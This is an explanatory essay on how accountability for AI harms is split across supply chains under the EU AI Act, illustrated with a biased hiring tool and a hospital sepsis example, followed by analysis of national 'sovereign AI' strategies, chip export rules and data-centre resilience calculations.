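Suppose a tool maker fine-tunes another company's general model to score job applications. A cloud company hosts the resulting tool, and a retailer uses it to choose whom to interview. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to an ethnic minority. The tool recommends only 20 of them (10 per cent), compared with 200 of the other 800 (25 per cent). Nothing in the applications explains the gap.

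Once the high-risk duties apply, the four companies would have to respond roughly as follows:

1. The retailer, as deployer, has to monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool is violating applicants' rights, it must stop using it and inform the tool maker and the authorities.
2. The tool maker, as provider, must investigate, then correct or withdraw the tool. It must also report the incident to the authorities if it is serious.
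3. The model's developer must give the tool maker the information and technical access that it needs to comply. Article 25 requires the two to set this out in a written agreement.
4. The cloud company, if it supplies a service that is part of the tool, needs a similar agreement. Its records could show which version of the model was running and when it changed.

Who can correct the fault depends on its cause:

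| Cause | Who can correct it |
|---|---|
| The general model rates the same work lower when the name is foreign | The developer, by retraining, or perhaps the tool maker, by hiding names |
| The tool maker trained the tool on a company's biased past decisions | The tool maker |
| The retailer told the tool to favour applicants from certain districts | The retailer, or the tool maker by removing the option |
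| The cloud company switched to a new version of the model | The cloud company, by restoring the old version if it still can |

Finding the cause is difficult because ethnicity is specially protected data. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they may not pass it on to other parties. The retailer could measure the gap and presumably share the percentages, but it could not send the tool maker a list of applicants with their ethnicity, which an engineer would want in order to compare individual scores. The restriction protects applicants' privacy but makes discrimination harder to trace from one company to the next.

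The rejected applicants would probably claim compensation from the retailer under discrimination law, which already applies. The AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and doesn't itself provide compensation.

### Suppliers who can't see each other

The example assumes that the four companies know about each other. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this is often untrue. Many AI products depend on a changing set of suppliers whose combined work produces the outcome. Each company has an "accountability horizon", beyond which it can't see who else is involved.

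Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, applies this to AI agents that analyse job applications. Such a system might combine several specialised agents, each with its own model, and use an online search engine. Because the system connects to the search engine only at runtime, the search company may not know that its service is helping to assess job applicants, even though a bad search result could affect an applicant's score. Article 25 exempts publicly available free and open-source tools from the need for a written agreement, but a search engine is rarely open source even if it is free to use.

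Engineers may also disagree with lawmakers about what their job includes. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that many regarded harms outside their own component as someone else's responsibility. Engineers divide software into modules so that they can work on one part without understanding the rest, which also makes it easy to leave ethical questions to the teams before or after them. The interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that a law dividing duties by component could reinforce it unless some firm is also responsible for the whole product.

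### What survives the journey downstream

Information can lose accuracy as it passes between companies. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with a hiring tool that relies on outside services to process CVs and recommendation letters. This matters under the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers make with high-risk systems.

A common way to explain a score is to change an applicant's details slightly and measure how the score responds. Testing every supplier's model this way can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which is expensive. The tool maker can instead combine its suppliers' explanations with its own by multiplying the effects along the chain. If an extra year of experience raises a CV rating by 3 points, and each of those points raises the final score by 2, the extra year adds 6 points to the final score.

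Every estimate contains some error. If both companies overestimate their effect by 10 per cent, the combined figure is 3.3 × 2.2 = 7.26, which is 21 per cent too high. With four companies the error would be 46 per cent. Random errors partly cancel out, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that they can still grow quickly. In simplified form, the expected squared error after d companies is at most

Cᵈ⁻¹ × e + K × (1 + C + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

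where e is the error in the most upstream company's explanation, and C and K depend on the models and on how noisy each estimate is. If C is 2 and both e and K are 1, the limit is 1 for one company, 3 for two, 7 for three and 15 for four. If C is below 1, the error stays bounded however long the chain is, so the danger depends on the quality of each explanation as well as the number of companies.

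They then simulated chains of different lengths, using small neural networks as the companies' models and invented applicants with 12 characteristics each. In each of 50 runs, they explained 100 decisions twice, once by combining the companies' explanations and once with access to the whole system. The two explanations differed more when the chain was longer or each company had more suppliers. Applicants who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. The simulation shows how the problem arises but doesn't measure how large it is in real hiring tools, which use far bigger models.

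Another experiment in the same study tested whether a fair model leads to a fair product. The researchers used photographs of land birds and water birds. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so a model may judge the bird by its background, much as a hiring model might judge an applicant by ethnicity. To discourage this, they trained each model to minimise

prediction error + α × unfairness

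where a larger α gives fairness more weight. They varied α from 0 to 25.6 for the original models, then fine-tuned these with other values. They also used three definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of false positives for both backgrounds, and repeated the original training 20 times. This produced more than 10,000 models.

The stronger the fairness requirement on the original model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost when it was made fair. The original developer's definition of fairness also affected the result more than the downstream developer's did. Yet the study's mathematical analysis shows that fine-tuning can undo the original fairness, though the downstream developer then does worse on its other goals. A legal duty to make general models fair would therefore not guarantee fair hiring tools, and it could limit what tool makers can achieve.

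The experiment probably exaggerates the original developer's influence, because the researchers fine-tuned only the final part of each neural network. A company that retrained the whole network would have more freedom. The theory is still a problem for the Commission's compute test, because retraining only the final part takes very little compute but could remove a property that the original developer had carefully built in.

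### What people can obtain after a harm

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to a harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. For the rejected applicants, the retailer could switch off the tool, reconsider their applications and pay damages, while the tool maker could start testing every update for bias. Each response has to be technically possible, and the companies involved must agree to it or be forced to carry it out.

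Their main example is an invented hospital that uses two AI products. One turns doctors' speech into text for patient records, and the other uses those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the speech product overall but makes it worse at recognising some medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The sepsis product then misses high-risk patients, and several hospitals decide not to renew their contracts for it. The sepsis company has lost customers because of another company's update, which it may not know about.

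The researchers consider how this might turn out in three kinds of market:

- If one company supplies everything, it can trace and fix the fault more easily. But it has little reason to admit the fault or pay compensation, and the hospital can't easily leave.
- If one company supplies all the models but another runs the patient records, the records company may notice the problem and press for a repair. The hospital may still have to give up the whole bundle of models to get rid of one.
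- If many companies compete, the hospital can replace the sepsis product quickly. However, the new one may fail in the same way if it relies on the same faulty text.

This analysis is based on the companies' likely incentives, without data on what patients or firms have obtained after being harmed. It does show that, under vertical integration, the company best able to find a fault may also be best able to hide it, a drawback that wouldn't show up in prices or market shares.

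### Sharing information, liability or whole companies

The AI Act mainly addresses these problems by requiring suppliers to share information. The tool maker could sign an agreement with every supplier, however far upstream, or each company could deal only with its direct suppliers and pass information along. Suppose 100 tool makers use the same AI agent service, which relies on four model developers. If every tool maker signs with all five companies, they need 500 agreements. If they sign only with the agent service, and the service signs with the four developers, they need 104.

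Schnurr prefers the second arrangement and would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could refuse to share information that the provider doesn't need to meet a specific legal duty, and could show trade secrets to a trusted third party instead of the provider. They could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed their product for such uses. These limits would protect small suppliers from large numbers of requests. They would also benefit large model developers, and Schnurr's paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

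A version number, a list of known failures or the source of a dataset can pass through several companies unchanged, but the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues suggest that an explanation or an estimate of risk can get worse at each step. For those, the tool maker would do better to test the upstream model directly. The written agreements that Article 25 requires can cover both the sharing of information and access for testing. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees much of the Act, was still preparing guidelines on value chain responsibilities and substantial modification in June 2026.

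Joint liability would give companies a stronger reason to cooperate. Suppose a court awards an applicant 10,000 euros and finds the tool maker 50 per cent responsible, the retailer 30 per cent and the model's developer 20 per cent, but the tool maker is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the applicant receives 5,000 euros. Under joint liability, the applicant can collect the full 10,000 from either of the other two, which then divide the tool maker's 5,000 between themselves.

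Joint liability protects the person least able to investigate the supply chain. But a developer with a small part in the harm might have to pay for all of it, and could respond by charging more or banning the use of its model in hiring tools. A powerful developer could also use its contracts to pass the cost back to its customers. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability allows joint liability, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so discrimination alone would not be enough for a claim.

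Lawmakers could also regulate whole companies, since many operate in several layers. These rules could cover a company's security, its internal tests and models that it never sells. They would help less with the hiring tool, whose four suppliers and users are separate companies. A rule that applied only to large companies would also miss a small one that made a dangerous change to an open-weight model.

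The July 2026 amendment moves partly in this direction for supervision. If the same corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office alone supervises both, with some exceptions. If a start-up builds the same system on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the start-up while the Commission supervises the model. Two identical hiring tools could therefore have different regulators because of who owns the model. This makes sense on the integration view, since a regulator that can examine both the model and the system is more likely to find a fault in how they work together.

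### Which risks fit a division by layer

Legal duties for each layer work best when a company can find the fault by examining its own part of the chain. A model developer can check its training data for illegal images and protect its model's parameters from theft. A cloud company can secure its servers, and an employer can make sure a person reviews rejected job applications. In these cases the law can name the responsible company in advance, and a regulator can check whether it did the work.

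Duties assigned by layer work badly when each part passes its own tests but the combination fails. The speech product in the hospital was better on average, and the sepsis product had not changed. To catch the failure, someone would have had to test the two together after the update, with doctors who had different accents. For a product with a stable design, the company that assembles it is the best choice to do this testing, provided its suppliers must announce updates before releasing them. The AI Act already makes this company the provider in most cases, but whether it gets advance notice depends on its contracts with suppliers.

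Duties are harder to assign by layer when an AI agent chooses its own tools, because the combination of agent and tools may exist for only a few seconds and no company has designed it. A search company can't reasonably test its service with every agent that might call it. The firm that runs the agent can restrict which tools the agent uses, record what each tool returns and stop the agent when something goes wrong. That firm should probably be the first to compensate anyone the agent harms, with a right to recover the money from a supplier whose fault it can prove.

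## Does a country need its own supply of every layer?

A law can set conditions for a foreign supplier, but it can't make that supplier keep selling. Many governments therefore want AI capacity at home, and they use layered frameworks to decide where to spend. Frost and colleagues cite Britain's Compute Roadmap, the EU's AI Factories and South Korea's National Sovereign AI Initiative as examples of these "sovereign AI" strategies. The United States uses a similar framework to sell other countries all the layers as a package.

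### The American export programme

President Trump ordered the programme in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reports that the rollout was slow and at times confused. Companies could not submit proposals until April 2026.

The terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies apply as a consortium, which must offer something in each of five layers:

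1. Hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for fields such as health care, farming or government

Energy is not a layer, but applicants may describe their energy plans. Most of the other rules concern nationality. An American company must lead each consortium. The hardware should have at least 51 per cent American content by value, though a lower figure doesn't automatically disqualify a proposal. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but not if its developer is from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

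In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" can supply the models or be the largest hardware supplier, but only for its home country. In principle, this would allow a package for France built around Mistral's models.

The government promotes its selected packages to foreign buyers. It also gives them priority in export licence reviews and refers companies for federal financing, but it does not guarantee a licence or a loan.

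By July 2026 the Department had received 78 applications. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that an official called this three times what the Department had expected, which implies an estimate of about 26. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) cites a Politico report that former officials had expected far more. Applicants did not need a buyer, so the number shows how many companies wanted government help but is weak evidence of foreign demand.

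On 16 November the Department selected the first 33 consortia. INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and Palo Alto Networks. Salesforce leads another. Its package combines its own cloud architecture, data tools and agent software with its own and other companies' models, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a presidential order now requires agencies to write in place of "AI". The technology is the same.)

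The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* explains that companies form a second type of consortium, called "on-demand", for a particular deal, and that it needs to cover only the layers the deal requires. This is a sensible change, since a country that already has data centres may want only models or security software. Applications for on-demand consortia were due to open on 30 November.

The largest agreement of that month may not be part of the export programme, which its announcement doesn't mention. On 23 November the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 of the chips are for Qatar's national AI company. The other 200,000, two-thirds of the total, are for data centres in Qatar that American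 companies operate. American officials will also monitor physical and remote access to the chips, as well as the checks made on customers.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of monitoring the panopticon effect. As Akimitsu summarises their argument, a state with jurisdiction over the centre of a network can learn from what passes through it, and can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. A buyer of American chips may have to accept monitoring even if the United States never cuts off the supply.

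### Europe builds and India subsidises

The European Union has put its main effort into one layer, computing. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Dublin in November 2026 that the EU plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about 30 billion euros, according to the news agency Xinhua. She put the cost of the wider goal, technological sovereignty, at 500 billion euros or more.

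The average gigafactory would cost about 4.3 billion euros. Under the Commission's original 2025 plan, each site would have about 100,000 advanced chips. At 40,000 dollars a chip, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, the chips alone would cost 4 billion dollars. Unless Europe finds another supplier, a large part of its spending on sovereignty will probably go to an American company and its Asian manufacturers.

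EuroStack is a proposal to fill in the other layers. The economist Francesca Bria and colleagues set it out in 2025 in a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It covers everything from raw materials and chips to cloud services, software, data and AI, and would cost about 300 billion euros over ten years. Companies that support the idea also want public bodies to "buy European", since a new cloud provider needs customers as well as grants. But if a European service costs a hospital 20 per cent more than a foreign one, the hospital pays for part of the policy, and the EuroStack budget does not include that cost.

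India, a middle-income country, has spread a much smaller sum across several layers. In March 2024 its cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about 1.25 billion dollars) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. About 44 per cent was for compute, 19 per cent each for start-ups and a centre that develops Indian models, 7 per cent for applications and 2 per cent for datasets. Most of the rest was for training people. In January 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the World Economic Forum that the country was working on all five layers of AI. His list, from energy to applications, was the same as Jensen Huang's.

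Working on a layer can mean very different things, though. For compute, the Indian government mostly subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent chips from private companies in India. This way, it avoids buying hardware that will soon be out of date. The policy makes compute cheaper for Indian developers but does little to protect them from an export ban, because the chips are mostly foreign designs.

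### The case for broad capacity

The usual argument for national capacity is that it protects a country from being cut off, and the rare-earth dispute of 2025 showed that this danger is real. Access to models can also be cut off. According to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the American government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restrictions in June 2026 after a security review. The government and the developer settled the matter between them, and a foreign customer would have had to wait for the result.

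According to Akimitsu, the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence this creates. On this view, a country that buys a cheap, complete stack from abroad could later find itself unable to refuse the seller's demands.

Broad capacity also improves a country's bargaining position, even if it rarely uses that capacity. Suppose a foreign AI service is worth 300 million dollars a year to a government. With no alternative, the government might pay almost that much. If a domestic service could do the same job for 130 million, the foreign supplier couldn't charge much more than 130 million. The domestic service could therefore save the government up to 170 million a year even if it didn't win the contract, although someone would have to pay to keep it ready.

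A second foreign supplier would lower the price as well as a domestic one would, but it would provide less protection, particularly if both foreign suppliers answer to the same government. For example, a single US export rule could stop two American cloud providers from serving the country, even if they compete with each other on price.

The third argument is that countries learn by producing, as China did with mineral refining, while a country that always imports doesn't get that experience. The argument is strongest when the activity teaches the skill the country lacks. Running a data centre teaches engineers how to keep thousands of chips working together, which is useful for training models, but it won't teach them how to make a chip.

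### The case for specialising

Frost and colleagues describe the main trade-off as between resilience and duplicated fixed costs. National capacity protects a country, but every country that builds its own pays for infrastructure that others already have.

Supplying every layer is much harder for small countries. According to Frost and colleagues, AI-related investment was about 4.9 per cent of American GDP in 2025. If a country with an economy one-fiftieth as large invested the same share, it would spend only one-fiftieth as much, but an advanced chip factory would cost it about as much as it would cost the United States. Frost and colleagues think a few places beyond the United States and China might produce full-stack AI giants, but suggest that smaller economies may do better in applications, fine-tuned models, computation tools or specialised data.

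This argument relies on comparative advantage, which means producing whatever requires giving up the least. If a country's 500 best AI engineers spend three years on a general model slightly worse than a free one, the country gives up the hospital and farming software they could have built instead.

A simple inequality makes the trade-off easier to examine. National capacity is worth its cost if

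p × L × r > F

where p is the yearly chance of being cut off, L the loss if that happens, r the fraction of the loss that the capacity would prevent, and F its extra yearly cost compared with importing. With invented figures:

| Option | Extra yearly cost | Share of a 5 billion dollar loss prevented | Worth it if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National computing centre that needs no foreign suppliers | 200 million dollars | 100% | 4% |
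| The same centre with imported chips | 200 million dollars | 50% | 8% |
| Tested backup plan with an open-weight model | 20 million dollars | 40% | 1% |

Cheap precautions can be worthwhile against a small risk, but an expensive centre needs a larger risk or other benefits to justify it. Nobody can measure p well, and preparation may lower it. If a country can manage without a supplier for two years, the supplier's government gains less by threatening the country and may not do so. The inequality therefore probably understates the value of being prepared.

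Specialising makes most countries richer, but it makes them secure only if others would struggle without their speciality. The Netherlands has no cloud company the size of Amazon, but the world's most advanced chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML, so a government that cut off the Netherlands would risk losing something in return. A country that specialises in farming applications has much less leverage, because its customers could replace those applications.

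### A public data centre after relations break down

Suppose a government spends 400 million dollars on 10,000 imported chips and puts them in its own data centre. Hospitals and the tax office use the centre, which runs a model from the country that supplied the chips. The two countries then fall out, and all sales and support stop.

Even before the dispute, the government had less freedom than an owner normally has. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian ministry would therefore need a licence for chips that an American cloud company could bring into Malaysia without one.

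The rule also applies to chips after they have been sold. If a data centre anywhere starts to supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China, its owner or operator needs an American licence. This requirement targets the rented capacity that Chinese developers have used to get around chip controls. The Commerce Department warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

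After the break, each layer would last for a different time. The periods below are rough assumptions for this example.

| Layer | What the state owns | What it can still run | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The power plant and grid | Everything, if it has fuel | Years with domestic fuel, perhaps weeks with imported fuel |
| Building | The site and cooling equipment | Everything, until a part fails that it can't replace | One to three years |
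| Chips | The chips, but not the designs or the means to make more | A shrinking number of them | Two to six years |
| System software | The right to use it | Installed versions, without security fixes | Months to years, depending on the licence |
| Data | Public records | Everything stored inside the country | No fixed limit |
| Closed model on the developer's servers | Nothing | Nothing | Less than a day |
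| Open-weight model on its own servers | A copy | The version it has | No fixed limit, but it becomes outdated |
| Applications | Its own code | Those that don't rely on foreign services | No fixed limit |

The estimate for chips depends more on demand than on breakdowns. Suppose 8 per cent of the chips fail each year and essential services need 6,000 of them. After t years, 10,000 × 0.92ᵗ chips still work, and the number falls to 6,000 after about six years. But if demand grows by 20 per cent a year, the services need 6,000 × 1.2ᵗ chips, and the centre runs short after

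ln(10,000 / 6,000) ÷ ln(1.2 / 0.92) ≈ 1.9 years

A starting stock of 12,000 chips would have lasted the government about 2.6 years. At 40,000 dollars each, the extra 2,000 chips would cost 80 million dollars and add about eight months. Officials could also gain time by limiting less important uses, which requires no upfront spending but may be unpopular.

The whole service stops when its first essential part does. If T₁ to Tₙ are the times for each part, the service lasts

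T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If the government relies on a closed model, T is less than a day, even though the chips could run for years. An open-weight model stored on the premises raises T to about two years, provided nothing else fails sooner. Storing the model costs very little. The main cost is testing it with the hospital and tax software. This should be done beforehand so that staff don't have to do it during a crisis.

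### How a checklist can mislead

On the American list of five layers, this government could claim hardware, data and applications, but not models or security. Storing someone else's open-weight model wouldn't add models to that list, since the country still wouldn't have a model developer, but it would let the service run for years instead of hours. A domestic chip factory would look much better on a checklist, but it would need ASML's machines, imported chemicals and foreign design software.

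A country can also tick off a layer while having only part of it. The first American layer includes both chips and cloud services, so a country with a cloud company and no chipmaker could claim to have it. The International Trade Administration says it will interpret the layers broadly so that companies can offer practical products. That is reasonable for an export catalogue, but a planner who copied the list could easily miss the country's most important dependency.

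Value is an equally poor guide. A package with 51 per cent American hardware can still include foreign memory or packaging that nobody in the United States could quickly replace. Akimitsu cites research by Richard Baldwin and Rebecca Freeman finding that measured exposure to foreign shocks understates the true exposure, because links further upstream are easy to overlook.

The American government doesn't rely on owning every layer. By July 2026 it had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, according to IANS. *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the State Department started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. If the country with the most complete stack needs this many partners, full self-sufficiency is not a realistic goal for a middle-income country. A better plan would list each essential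 supplier, how long the country could manage without it, and what it would cost to extend that time.

### What would show that these programmes work

Governments usually announce how much they will spend and how many chips they will buy, but neither figure shows what users pay. Suppose the centre with 10,000 chips costs 175 million dollars a year, including depreciation. It can provide up to 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so each hour costs about 2 dollars if the chips are always busy. At 40 per cent use, each useful hour costs 5 dollars. If a commercial cloud charges 3 dollars, the public centre is cheaper only when its chips are busy more than two-thirds of the time.

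Contract renewals by hospitals and companies that are free to leave would be more convincing than high use alone, because a ministry can fill a data centre by ordering other ministries to use it.

It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the American programme. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme should serve as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue regardless. The Commerce Department could compare the foreign sales of the 33 selected consortia with those of the other 45 applicants. This comparison would be biased, since the Department presumably chose stronger proposals and may select some of the others later. The Department could reduce the bias by comparing selected proposals with similar ones that narrowly missed selection, and by publishing how long licence reviews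 took for each group.

Resilience is the easiest of these to test directly, but governments seem least likely to publish the results. A country could disconnect its public data centre from foreign networks and support for a month, then record which services stopped, how soon, and how long staff took to restore them. A month would be too short to reveal a shortage of chips, so auditors would also need to count spare parts and check when software licences expire. If hospitals kept working throughout, that would be better evidence of independence than a checklist showing domestic supply at every layer.
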